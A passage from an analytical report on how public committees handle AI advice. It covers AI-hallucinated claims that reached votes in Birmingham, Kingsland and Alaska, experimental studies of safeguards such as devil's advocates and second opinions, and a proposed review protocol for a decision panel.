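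Finally, a rising caseload can use up the time meant for checking. If managers see that the invented panel can decide 300 cases in 100 hours, they may make 300 the monthly target. A five-minute check of each case would take another 25 hours, and members without that time will probably check less. This is an inference, since no source here has followed an agency through the process. However, Swaroop and colleagues found a related effect in an earlier experiment with 159 people. Participants alternated between working with and without the clocks, and those who had worked against the clock kept up much of their faster pace after the clock disappeared. A panel that speeds up to clear a backlog may likewise find it hard to slow down again.

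## How do errors in AI-written papers reach a vote?

In Birmingham, in Kingsland, Georgia, and in Alaska, officials didn't properly check AI-generated material and passed on its errors, and committee members seem to have assumed that a finished paper had already been checked. This evidence comes from official inquiries and news reports about working committees rather than from experiments, and it is better at showing how the errors got through than whether they changed a decision. Birmingham's committee had already made its decision when the best-known error appeared. Kingsland withdrew its data-centre ordinance after a dispute about a missing public hearing, but ChatGPT probably did affect the fees in another of its ordinances.

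### The match that never took place

Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group brings together the council, the police and other bodies to advise on safety at large events. In October 2025 it decided that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should get no tickets for a football match against Aston Villa due on 6 November.

Two inquiries examined recordings of the group's meetings and the papers it received. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, conducted one and reported to the Home Secretary in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). The Home Affairs Committee, a committee of members of parliament, conducted the other and published *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

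| October 2025 | What the police provided | What the group did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | A spoken briefing that was largely accurate | Its chair later asked the police for a clearer reason to exclude away fans |
| 10 October | A letter with false claims about violence at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search | – |
| 16 October | A spoken briefing that did not repeat those claims | Decided on the ban |
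| 24 October | A written report with more false claims, including an invented match | Reconsidered the ban, which stayed in place |

According to the written report, Maccabi's most recent UK match was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. Someone in the police force had searched with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and one of Cooke's interviewees called the result an "AI hallucination", a false statement that a language model presents as fact.

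The force's dedicated intelligence structure should have validated this material, but some of it bypassed that structure, and the officer responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The most senior level of the force approved the report anyway. That approval seemed to imply that the material had been validated, but the report reached the group without that check. The chair had specifically asked for information robust enough for the group to rely on.

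The force then took six weeks, under questioning from parliament, to trace the sentence to its source. On 1 December the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the Home Affairs Committee that it came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said it came from a Google search and the force did not use AI. Six days later he wrote to correct this. The MPs concluded that nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence, and they saw evidence that its use was unauthorised.

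The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) is investigating five people, including Guildford. In August 2026 the IOPC said that one of them, a staff member, was alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone should face a disciplinary hearing.

Some of the errors seem unrelated to AI. The letter of 10 October put the number of Dutch police officers deployed in Amsterdam at 2,000, and the report two weeks later put it at 5,000. The Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that the true figure was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 officers only in connection with a match in Paris. Guildford later called the 5,000 a "professional assumption". Even a reader who knew nothing about Amsterdam could have noticed the discrepancy by comparing the letter with the report.

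### Would Birmingham have banned the fans anyway?

The invented match cannot have caused the decision of 16 October, because it first reached the group eight days later. The IOPC says the report of 24 October "underpinned" the ban. If the inspectorate's dates are right, the report can only have underpinned the decision to keep the ban, not the original one.

Other AI-generated material arrived before the decision, in the letter of 10 October. The spoken briefing on the 16th left out the letter's false claims, but Cooke points out that they would have been in the minds of the commanders who recommended the ban. The violence in Amsterdam was the "tipping point" in the force's thinking, and the Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about it came from Copilot. So AI may have strengthened the case for a ban before the decision was made.

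However, the police already wanted to exclude away fans by 9 October, when the chair asked them for a clearer reason. So the false claims in the letter were probably there to support a conclusion they had already reached. That fits Cooke's finding of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and believe evidence for what you already think. It also resembles selective adherence, because an officer who expects trouble from a club's fans has little reason to question a search result about trouble they caused in the past.

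The police also had real grounds for concern. They had intelligence that some local people were being urged to arm themselves against the visitors, and they expected large protests. Two councillors who had campaigned against the match sat on the group, and the MPs could not say with confidence that the decision was free of political influence.

The false evidence was most likely to matter on 24 October, because the chair had promised to consider the question afresh. But the invented match was one item in a longer document, in which Cooke lists seven other inaccuracies. For instance, the report said that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, whereas the Dutch police said that one Maccabi fan had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Without the sentence about West Ham, the report's argument would have been almost the same.

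The two inquiries differ somewhat on how much the group could have done. Cooke writes that the force argued so strongly that members had little or no option but to accept the ban. The Home Affairs Committee puts more responsibility on the group, because the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. It also concludes that such groups are not equipped to challenge police evidence when a safety decision has national political consequences. Both may be right, because members could have looked up a football result but had no way to test secret intelligence.

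Nobody corrected the evidence in time to help the fans, who missed the match. The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

### An ordinance in under a minute

Kingsland, Georgia, is a US city of about 20,000 people. Its city manager, Lee Spell, heard rumours of a data centre and found that the city had no building standards for one. He obtained rules that DeKalb County, also in Georgia, had proposed, according to Steven Hsieh's investigation for Transformer, *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). Spell gave Hsieh the history of his free ChatGPT account, which contained 1,974 conversations.

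On 23 December 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT the DeKalb rules and asked it to rewrite them as an ordinance for Kingsland. He had a draft in less than a minute, according to *El pueblo de EEUU al que gobierna ChatGPT* in the Uruguayan newspaper El País. Before the council passed the ordinance 3–0 on 9 March 2026, one councillor said he did not know who had written it but that they had done a very good job.

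The AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) states that nobody told the council about the AI before the vote. The councillor's compliment is consistent with that.

Parts of the ordinance did not fit the city. It allowed the largest data centres in "Heavy Industrial" districts, which Kingsland's code reportedly does not have, according to Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*. It also let the city manager approve an alternative to the required cooling system, a power that Kingsland usually gives to its planning commission or council. Councillors were therefore voting to give that power to the official whose office had prepared the draft. Nothing suggests that Spell asked ChatGPT to include it.

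Eleven weeks passed between the draft and the vote, which is plenty of time to compare a list of zoning districts with the city's code, so lack of time doesn't explain why these problems survived. The speed of the drafting may still have contributed, because someone who adapts another county's rules by hand has to decide what to do with each clause and might notice a district that the city lacks. But people who copy rules from elsewhere make this kind of mistake too, and the error alone doesn't prove that ChatGPT made the ordinance worse.

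The ordinance ran into trouble in April, when Emily Floore, who runs a local environmental group, told Spell that the council had skipped the public hearing that Georgia law requires before a zoning decision. Spell asked ChatGPT to reword his reply so that it would not sound as if the city had broken the law. He told Transformer that a hearing might not have been necessary because the ordinance did not explicitly amend the zoning code.

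On 4 May the city proposed to suspend the ordinance for 90 days. In its public notice, the city said that staff needed to review how the ordinance fitted its zoning rules and whether the council should have taken further steps before adopting it, according to News4Jax's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). The notice included an apology from Spell, which ChatGPT had also drafted, according to Tom's Hardware. A week later the council rescinded the ordinance by 4–0 and imposed a 365-day ban on data-centre applications.

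The ordinance was withdrawn because the city had not held the required hearing, which it had to arrange no matter who wrote the text or how well. The ordinance's poor fit with the zoning rules may have contributed, since both problems appear in the notice. The drafting may also have made the missing hearing easier to overlook. If the text had stated that it amended the zoning code, somebody might have realised sooner that it needed a hearing.

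The reversal seems to have come before the mistakes did much damage. Eleven days after the vote, a businessman had applied to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres, but he withdrew the request hours before the planning board was due to meet on 4 May.

### A fee that nobody recognised

A less prominent Kingsland ordinance is better evidence that AI can change what a council decides. In October 2025 Spell asked ChatGPT in one sentence for an ordinance on backflow, which is when water flows the wrong way and contaminates the supply. ChatGPT offered a fuller version, then a resolution setting fees, then a guide for staff and customers, and Spell accepted each offer. The whole conversation took three minutes, according to El País. Two weeks later the council approved the package almost word for word.

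The city's water superintendent, Brian Gaddy, said he had read the ordinance before it went to the council. But when Hsieh asked him about the fees, he did not recognise a $50 charge for inspections, and he said a $25 annual charge for registering each device was a mistake and should have been payable only once. Over ten years, the owner of one device would owe $250 in registration fees instead of $25.

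Gaddy may have checked the ordinance carefully and still never seen the fee figures, because ChatGPT had proposed putting the fees in a separate resolution. A council that heard "the superintendent has read it" could easily have thought he had approved both documents.

Here AI probably did change the outcome, because the city's own expert intended a different fee. Spell's one-sentence request didn't specify an amount, and he accepted ChatGPT's offer of a fee resolution. ChatGPT supplied the amount itself, where a person would normally have asked someone. A fee is a policy choice, so the council was voting on a decision that perhaps no official had consciously made.

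It is also unclear who made the decisions in other ordinances. One required small homes to stand at least 500 feet from existing single-family subdivisions, and Spell could not remember whether he or ChatGPT had picked the distance. When Hsieh asked the reason for part of a resolution that paused apartment building, Spell told him to ask GPT. Even if these rules are sensible, a city that can't explain them does poorly on the test of lawful procedure with reasons.

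Spell maintains that every ordinance gets human review. That could be true even of the one with the wrong fee, because "review" can mean anything from checking each figure against a source to reading the text for tone. He also said the city would use ChatGPT's text as written if it met his needs. In November 2025 the council voted 4–0 to adopt an anti-discrimination policy that ChatGPT had produced from a single prompt four days earlier. Only the contact details had been changed. The policy has no known errors, and a standard text may have been all the city needed.

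### Studies that did not exist

The Alaska Beacon, a news website, reported in October 2024 that Alaska's education commissioner, Deena Bishop, had used generative AI to draft a resolution on restricting mobile phones in schools. The version on the state's website did not mention AI and supported the proposal by citing academic studies that did not exist.

Bishop said she had noticed the problem and sent board members correct citations before they met. The board adopted the resolution, which told the education department to write a model policy for schools. But the Beacon found that the corrected version still contained some of the invented material. One statement about lower stress and better results still cited a study that did not exist, and the replacement link led to research on a different question.

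This correction failed, which shows why replacing a reference is not always enough. If a person writes a claim from a study and gets the reference wrong, correcting the reference solves the problem. But when software invents the study, the claim may also have no basis, so the author has to check whether it is true. Finding a new source for the same sentence can leave a false claim in place and make it look better supported.

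The board might well have passed the resolution without the invented studies. Restricting phones in schools had support for other reasons, and the resolution only started work on a model policy, which left time to look at real research. The department changed the online document after the Beacon asked for the studies, but the board's decision stood.

It is not always clear whether AI caused the errors in a paper. The consultancy Deloitte gave Wellington City Council, in New Zealand, a report on the council's staffing that contained documented errors. Those errors don't establish the mayor's claim about AI, because consultants can also make such errors without it. Showing that AI was responsible requires evidence such as Spell's chat history or the interview in which a police employee identified Copilot.

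### Why a finished paper looks as if someone has checked it

A committee cannot redo all the work behind its papers. Councillors rely on the city manager to know the zoning code, and a safety group relies on the police to know what happened at earlier matches. This usually makes sense, because rechecking everything would take as long as preparing it and could use up any time the AI had saved.

Errors are more likely to reach a vote when the people who handle a paper before the committee also rely on each other to catch them. As an invented example, suppose three officials handle a paper, and each would find a particular error half the time if they looked for it. If all three look, the error survives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent of the time. If each trusts the others and looks only one time in five, each finds the error 10 per cent of the time, and it survives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73 per cent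 of the time. The committee would see three approvals in either case.

The Birmingham case is the closest to this pattern. A search result went into a document, which a commander presented and senior officers approved. The group's members then received it from an organisation whose job includes checking intelligence. In Kingsland the chain was shorter, and the superintendent may have looked at only part of the package.

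AI probably makes a problem that already existed worse. Writing an ordinance with definitions, size limits and a fee schedule normally takes a good deal of thought, so a polished draft used to be some evidence of work. ChatGPT can produce an equally polished draft in under a minute. False details can also look like research. The sentence about West Ham gave a competition and an exact date, so a reader might reasonably assume that somebody had looked them up.

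This explanation is an inference from a few cases. The committees may have had other reasons to vote as they did, and a 3–0 vote can come from three people who read the paper closely and liked it. Birmingham's group also trusted police claims that apparently came from human misunderstanding, so deference to the police would by itself explain much of its behaviour.

Discussion can fix errors like those in Birmingham and Alaska, because a member who finds that a match or a study does not exist can quickly prove it to everyone else. But someone has to check first, and a finished paper gives members little reason to. The Allegheny County call screeners who saw wrong risk scores could check them against the records and the allegation, but committee members who receive only the paper have nothing to check it against.

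Members sometimes raise the use of AI before a vote. In September 2026, two commissioners in Fulton County, Georgia, argued about AI ahead of a meeting, after one commissioner said that software had drafted some agenda items in whole or in part (WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026)). Members who know this can tell which papers to question, but they would still need a rule about who checks the sources.

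### How often does this happen?

An error rate can't be calculated from these cases, because they became known through their failures. Three bad papers could come from 30 that AI helped to write or from 30,000. Researchers would need to count all such papers, including the ones that caused no trouble, and compare them with papers that officials wrote alone.

Many of Spell's 1,974 conversations had nothing to do with ordinances, so they don't give that count. Early on, he mainly used ChatGPT to correct emails. Two broadcasters requested two years of ChatGPT logs from nearly a dozen cities in Washington state, and most of the logs they obtained also showed routine work, such as fixing code, formatting spreadsheets and summarising meeting notes, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025).

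The known cases probably also over-represent mistakes that are easy to expose. Anyone can search for an invented football match or academic study and find nothing. A fee that is payable every year instead of once is harder to notice because it looks normal. Gaddy recognised that mistake only when a reporter asked him about it, months after the council had voted.

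## Which procedures help a committee use AI well?

The most common safeguard against bad AI advice is a rule that people make the final decision. Birmingham's safety group, Kingsland's council and Alaska's school board all had the final say, but AI-generated errors still reached them. Other procedures specify what members should do before, when and after they receive the AI's advice. Researchers have tested most of these procedures only on individuals, and have apparently tested none in a controlled comparison involving public committees at work.

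### Leaving the final say to people

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. People often fail to catch an algorithm's errors, so the rules give little protection. Yet they reassure people that the algorithm is safe to adopt, which reduces scrutiny of it. An agency can then introduce a poor tool and avoid responsibility for the harm it does. Green accepts that oversight might be a reasonable compromise if it worked.

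AI decision support can work when people have information that the tool lacks, as Larimer County's child-protection teams and Allegheny County's call screeners did. The volunteers who judged Florida defendants had no such information, and their groups accepted most of the AI's errors.

This reply to Green holds only where an agency can show that its staff have such information and use it. Kingsland's water superintendent knew what the fees should be, but he may never have seen the page that listed them.

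Treatment boards in Spain's prisons are a real example of this problem, because they use a 30-year-old risk table when they decide on temporary release. According to Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025), the prison administration calls the table "just another tool" and says the decisive factor is a full study by the prison's technical team. Civio also reports the charge that the score is a "whitewash" for the board and a compelling reason in court. Both accounts could be true if a board decides on other grounds and then cites the score because a judge will find it hard to dispute.

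### What an override rate can prove

From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Software calculated the profile from 24 pieces of information, and a clerk could accept or change it. Early statistics suggest that clerks changed just under 1 in 100 profiles, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. The main reason was that they lacked time to consider the result in detail, but they also feared trouble from supervisors if anyone later questioned the decision.

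Those reasons are better evidence of weak oversight than the override rate, because the rate's meaning depends on how often the software was wrong. If it was wrong in 1 case in 100, the clerks could have corrected every error, but if it was wrong in 20 cases in 100, they corrected at most one error in 20. They could also influence a profile without overriding it, because they chose which of 22 set answers best matched what a person had told them about the main obstacle to finding work.

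In an official evaluation, 80 per cent of the job centres concluded that the system needed to change. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that the system breached the constitution, and the government decided to scrap it by December 2019.

Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi, a tool that rates a prisoner's risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. About 100 staff members validate its ratings and can disagree with them. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, estimated that they agreed with the tool "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

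Some of that agreement comes from the tool's design. Psychologists, social workers and other staff interview each prisoner and enter their assessments of up to 43 risk factors, so the rating already reflects professional judgement.

An official report from 2014 found that RisCanvi gave a medium or high rating to 77 per cent of people who reoffended, and a low rating to 57 per cent of those who did not. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82 per cent of predictions of reoffending were wrong. Together, these figures imply that about 11 per cent of the prisoners reoffended. For every 1,000 prisoners, that gives:

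| RisCanvi's rating | Reoffended | Did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high | 84 | 383 |
| Low | 25 | 508 |

If validators change at most 50 ratings in 1,000, they can correct no more than about an eighth of the 408 that turn out wrong. But this does not prove automation bias, because nobody could have known in advance which 383 people would not reoffend. A medium or high rating means someone is more likely than most to reoffend, but most people with these ratings still do not. Camps was also describing a later version of the tool.

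Agreeing with the tool may be sensible. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison, then let them revise their answers after seeing a prediction from a machine-learning version of the risk assessment tool RisCanvi. The participants included professionals who use the real tool. Predictions became slightly more accurate in every group. One of the researchers helped create RisCanvi, which is a reason for some caution.

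Another of them, Castillo Ocaranza, writes that the tool is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If so, validators who overrode it more often might keep more people in prison without making better predictions. Evidence of automation bias would have to come from cases in which validators accepted a rating they had good reason to reject. An agency could look for such cases by having staff rate some prisoners without seeing the tool's rating.

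### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many that public bodies use to make decisions about people. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override or stop them, and remain aware of automation bias.

Article 14's awareness requirement is modest. The article doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch, and a warning on the screen could raise awareness without changing any decision. The article is more specific about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. In most uses of these systems, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

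These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as assessing whether someone will reoffend, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

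*El Estado algorítmico*, a Spanish legal study that discusses RisCanvi, concludes that the Act's oversight requirement is ineffective in practice. The requirement has not taken effect, so this conclusion is a forecast based on how officials use existing systems. The study calls for a "reserve of humanity" that would restore qualitative analysis and empathetic deliberation to public decisions, but a committee would still need to know how to conduct that deliberation.

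### Procedures and who has tested them

| Procedure | Who took part in the best test |
|---|---|
| Recording each member's view before showing the AI's output | Groups have used it, but without a comparison |
| Making people think before they see the answer | Individuals |
| Giving facts or a score instead of a recommendation | Individuals |
| An AI devil's advocate | Groups |
| An AI that voices a minority member's view | Nobody yet |
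| Discussing points of disagreement with the AI | Individuals |
| Second opinions from people or several AIs | Individuals |
| Combining separate human and AI ratings | Individuals |
| Checking sources before the meeting | Nobody yet |
| Auditing a sample of decisions | Nobody yet |

### Write first, then look

If each member writes down a provisional decision before seeing the AI's output, the AI can't influence those initial views, and the chair can see how many people change their minds afterwards. In the earlier voting example, the five members did best with a single AI when they voted first and used it only to settle close splits.

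Earlier research tested this idea on individuals. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied "cognitive forcing", which means designing software to make people think before they use its answer, for example by asking for their own answer first or making them wait. This reduced over-reliance, but Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) point out in *Does More Advice Help?* that it can also increase under-reliance.

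Having people answer before they see the AI's answer only partly protects them from its mistakes. In an experiment reported in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), people made a prediction before they saw the AI's prediction and explanation. When the AI was wrong, their final answer still matched the AI's 65 per cent of the time.

The nominal group technique, a structured method for making a group decision, is practical for small groups. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) used it in *Competent but Rigid*, where ten committees, each with two English teachers and an AI, ranked three student essays. Everyone spent up to 15 minutes scoring the essays in silence, then took turns, in random order, presenting their rankings. After another 15 minutes of discussion, they voted separately.

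The teachers thought the AI could make the result fairer and more objective, but found that it could not follow the discussion or build on other people's points. A researcher controlled when the AI spoke, within fixed rules. The study did not measure accuracy or include committees that used another method, so it cannot show whether silent scoring improved the rankings.

Answering first has two main drawbacks. It slowed Swaroop and colleagues' hurried volunteers, and it may lead people to defend what they have written, as the puzzle groups that talked first seem to have done. People might feel less committed to a private note than to a view they have announced to colleagues, but these experiments did not test that.

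### A score or a recommendation?

A committee can adopt a recommendation to "investigate" without asking why. If it receives only a score or a list of facts, it has to work out what follows from them. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people working alone thought more analytically when an AI gave explanations without recommending an answer.

Child-protection agencies have used both approaches. Larimer County has used a score, and Allegheny County has used some default decisions, but the counties differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which approach works better.

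The way a score is presented also affects how people use it. Portela and colleagues review research in which clinicians predicted more accurately with numbers than with categories such as "high risk", perhaps because professionals disagree about where each category begins. In another study they cite, people thought a risk was higher when they saw it as a frequency, such as 20 people in 100, than when they saw it as a percentage, such as 20%.

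Clinicians in the research they review also hardly distinguished between a person's probability of violence and that person's rank among others. This is a particular problem with a score like the 17 out of 20 in the imaginary morning meeting, which people could easily mistake for an 85 per cent risk, although the chance of foster care at that score is far lower. Showing the percentage most prominently would take little effort, but it might not be enough, since Larimer's teams seem not to have discussed the percentages on their screen.

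Leaving out the AI's recommendation slows the committee somewhat, because members have to agree on how much risk justifies action. It also doesn't prevent anchoring.

### An AI that argues against the AI

A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view to test it. People often do this unconvincingly because they don't believe what they are saying, and they may worry about annoying their colleagues. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 as the devil's advocate. Their study is the strongest test of any of these procedures on groups.

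The 350 online volunteers formed 120 groups of two or three. As in the team's earlier experiment, they judged whether real Florida defendants would reoffend. Each member made a private prediction before seeing the AI's. The group then held a text discussion, and the majority decided.

To give the prediction model a blind spot, the researchers trained it without data on Black defendants who had relatively few earlier crimes. In the experiment, its predictions were correct for 37.5 per cent of these defendants and 62.5 per cent of the others.

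The study tested four versions of the devil's advocate. Each opposed either the model's prediction or the group's initial majority, and either posted three short objections at the start or took part throughout. The interactive version that opposed the model read each message, checked whether the writer was arguing for the model's prediction, and if so replied with a question or objection.

Groups with that version of the devil's advocate were more accurate than groups with no devil's advocate (p = 0.047). The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points, which is roughly half a case out of the eight each group judged. The result is fragile because the researchers compared four versions with the same control group. Even if none of them worked, the chance that at least one would reach p < 0.05 could be as high as one in five.

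No version of the devil's advocate significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong predictions. The gain in accuracy came mainly from familiar kinds of defendant rather than from those in the model's blind spot, where groups most needed help. The devil's advocate received the model's prediction but no information about its training data, so it had no basis for objecting more strongly in those cases. A current language model would probably argue better than GPT-3.5, but it would still need information about where the prediction model tends to fail.

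The most accurate groups, which had a devil's advocate, held the longest discussions and enjoyed them least. Their members rated their own performance lowest, and rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a devil's advocate. A public body that relied on a satisfaction survey might therefore abandon a procedure that improved accuracy.

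Opposing the majority had no clear effect on accuracy. Passing on an objection that an outnumbered member actually holds might help that member more. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that lets a member send a private message to an AI, which rewrites it and presents it to the group as the AI's own opinion. If nobody sends a message, the AI writes its own counterargument.

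Lee and colleagues describe the design but report no test with users. They acknowledge that amplifying a minority view without checking it could introduce new biases. Hiding the source could also be a problem in a hidden profile. If one social worker knows that a violent partner has returned, colleagues need to ask how she knows and when it happened, and an AI that has only her message cannot tell them. A public body would also have to decide how to record a member's objection that appears to come from software.

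### Talking through a disagreement

Most AI advice comes as a complete answer, but a person may agree with only part of the reasoning. Ma and colleagues tested a system that lets a person and the AI discuss the parts they disagree on. The 153 participants, who had all won places on US graduate programmes, worked individually to predict whether applicants would receive an offer.

Participants who used the new system estimated how much each part of an application, such as grades, raised or lowered the applicant's chances. The screen then showed the AI's estimates beside theirs, and they could discuss any difference in writing. The AI could also revise its estimate, using this formula:

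new AI estimate = [(1 − *U*) × AI estimate + *S* × person's estimate] ÷ (1 − *U* + *S*)

*U* is the AI's uncertainty, from 0 to 1, and *S* is the strength that the software assigns to the person's argument. Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 10 points to the chance of an offer, and the person estimates 30. If *U* is 0.2 and *S* is 0.8, the two estimates get equal weight and the AI's estimate moves to 20.

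| | AI prediction with an explanation | Discussion with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 65% | 47% |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was right | 29% | 32% |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

People without AI scored between the discussion and explanation groups, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from either group's. The experiment shows that discussion was better than an explanation, but not that it was better than having no AI.

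The researchers had chosen four difficult cases, and the AI was right about only half of them. That favours any procedure that makes people more sceptical. If participants had behaved in the same way with an AI of accuracy *a*, the two methods would have been equally accurate when:

0.68*a* + 0.53(1 − *a*) = 0.71*a* + 0.35(1 − *a*)

This gives *a* = 0.86. With a more accurate AI, the discussion would have lowered accuracy slightly and taken seven times as long. The exact figure is uncertain because the difference in under-reliance could be due to chance, and people might behave differently with a better AI. Still, the estimate suggests keeping long discussions for cases where the AI is unreliable.

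The discussions also helped some people notice bias in the AI, which favoured American applicants over Asian ones because of its training data. But only 15 of the 48 people who discussed cases with it noticed a bias, so discussion doesn't replace testing a tool for discrimination.

Unlike these participants, committee members may give the AI conflicting arguments, and its estimate would depend on how it weighs them. A forceful member could shift the estimate, and the others might then treat the revised estimate as independent support for that member.

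### More advisers

Lu and colleagues tested second opinions in three experiments, with 428, 516 and 336 people. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI. When a second opinion always appeared beside the AI's, people followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Whether the second opinion was labelled as coming from a person or another AI made little difference.

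Second opinions caused problems mostly when they contradicted the AI and the AI was right. In the third experiment, people could choose when to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once followed fewer of the AI's errors without rejecting more of its right answers, but only when the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. Those who asked may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. A committee chair could still reasonably try asking for second opinions only on doubtful cases.

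Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested whether people decide better with advice from several AIs than from one. The 348 participants made their own predictions before seeing advice from up to five AIs, each of which was right 70 per cent of the time. Three AIs led to better final decisions than one in two of the three tasks. For example, accuracy in predicting someone's income rose from 70.6 to 73.7 per cent. Five AIs brought no further improvement.

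Agreement among the AIs had a strong influence. The table covers people who had three AIs and whose first answer differed from the majority of them.

| Task | Kept a right answer against three AIs | Kept a right answer against two of the three | Accepted a correction from three AIs | Accepted a correction from two of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Predicting reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
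| Predicting dating choices | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

One dissenting AI on the panel made it much easier for people to keep a right answer, but also made them less willing to accept a correction. Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because the AIs were more accurate when they agreed. However, they had all learned from the same dataset, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts. A committee that consults three chatbots has the same problem, and may give their agreement more weight than it should.

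A committee can also keep human and AI ratings separate until the end and then combine them. *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making* compares public managers' ratings of 2,000 real job candidates with an AI's. Its results suggest that combining the two may reduce ethnic bias.

The benefit of averaging a manager's rating with an AI's depends on the two having different biases. Suppose a manager underrates a candidate by 4 points and an AI overrates the same candidate by 2. Their average is 1 point too low. If the AI also underrates the candidate, by 2 points, the average is 3 points too low, which is better than the manager's rating but worse than the AI's. An agency would need to know which way each errs before adopting the method.

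A fixed formula is quick, but it gives software part of the decision. The formula could not account for anything a candidate said in an interview unless someone had included it in a rating. Berger and colleagues' simulated procedure has a second person, rather than a formula, settle disagreements, but it did worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong.

### Checks outside the meeting

Checking sources before the meeting would probably have caught the invented football match in Birmingham and the invented studies in Alaska. The Home Office pilot shows that such checks can find errors, but it does not show how many bad decisions they prevent.

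Making one person responsible for checking probably helps. In the earlier example of three officials who relied on each other, an error survived 73 per cent of the time. If one of them has to check every time, and so finds the error half the time, while the other two don't change, it survives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 41 per cent of the time. The benefit could be smaller if naming a checker leads the other two to stop looking altogether, but the error would then survive 50 per cent of the time, which is still better than 73 per cent.

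The checker has to open the original source and confirm that it supports the claim. This would also have exposed Alaska's failed correction.

An audit after the decisions can find problems that nobody raised at the time. A second panel could decide a random sample of the cases again from the original files, without the AI. The sample must include cases in which the first panel and the AI agreed, because a panel that relies too much on the AI tends to agree with it.

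RisCanvi shows why auditing the software is not enough. It had no outside audit for its first 11 years, according to AlgorithmWatch. Later, the audit firm Dribia examined data from 2015 to 2020 and found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality, according to Euronews (2024). It also found that the tool failed to detect the risk of reoffending among prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison. Validators can use that finding, but the agency can't tell from it whether they were already correcting the mistake.

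Small audits can estimate error rates only roughly. If a panel audits ten cases a month and finds errors in 12 of the 120 it examines in a year, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 15 per cent. An audit of this size might reveal a serious failure, but not a rise from 10 to 13 per cent. As with Nevada's referees, the agency also needs to know how often two panels disagree on the same case when neither has AI.

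### A protocol for one panel

The steps below are a proposal to test, since nobody has tried them together. They are designed for the hypothetical five-member panel that decides 200 cases a month and spends 20 minutes on each case with AI, compared with 30 without it.

1. **Check the papers.** Before the meeting, one named member spends five minutes per case opening the sources for any AI-written claim that could change the decision.
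2. **Write first.** Members study the file without the AI's score or recommendation. Each takes two minutes to write down a provisional decision, the main reason for it and any relevant fact that the others may not know.
3. **Share facts before opinions.** The chair reads out those facts, then the provisional decisions.
4. **Show the score.** The panel sees it as a percentage, with a short list of what the software leaves out and where it tends to fail.
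5. **Spend time on disagreement.** If at least four members agree and the score gives no reason to doubt them, the panel decides. Otherwise it takes ten more minutes to discuss the specific points in dispute, and one member makes the case against the score.
6. **Vote privately and give reasons.** The chair notes how many members changed their minds and why. The reasons must make sense to the person affected without mentioning the score.
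7. **Audit ten cases a month.** A second panel of five decides them without AI, taking 30 minutes for each.

The protocol includes a case against the score because the devil's advocate experiment weakly supports it. It leaves out routine second opinions because they did not improve accuracy. It has members share facts before opinions, based on the hidden-profile experiments.

AI saves this panel ten minutes per case, or 167 hours of members' time a month. The protocol uses much of that:

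| Step | Hours of staff time a month |
|---|---|
| Checking papers | 17 |
| Writing provisional decisions | 33 |
| Extra discussion in one case out of five | 33 |
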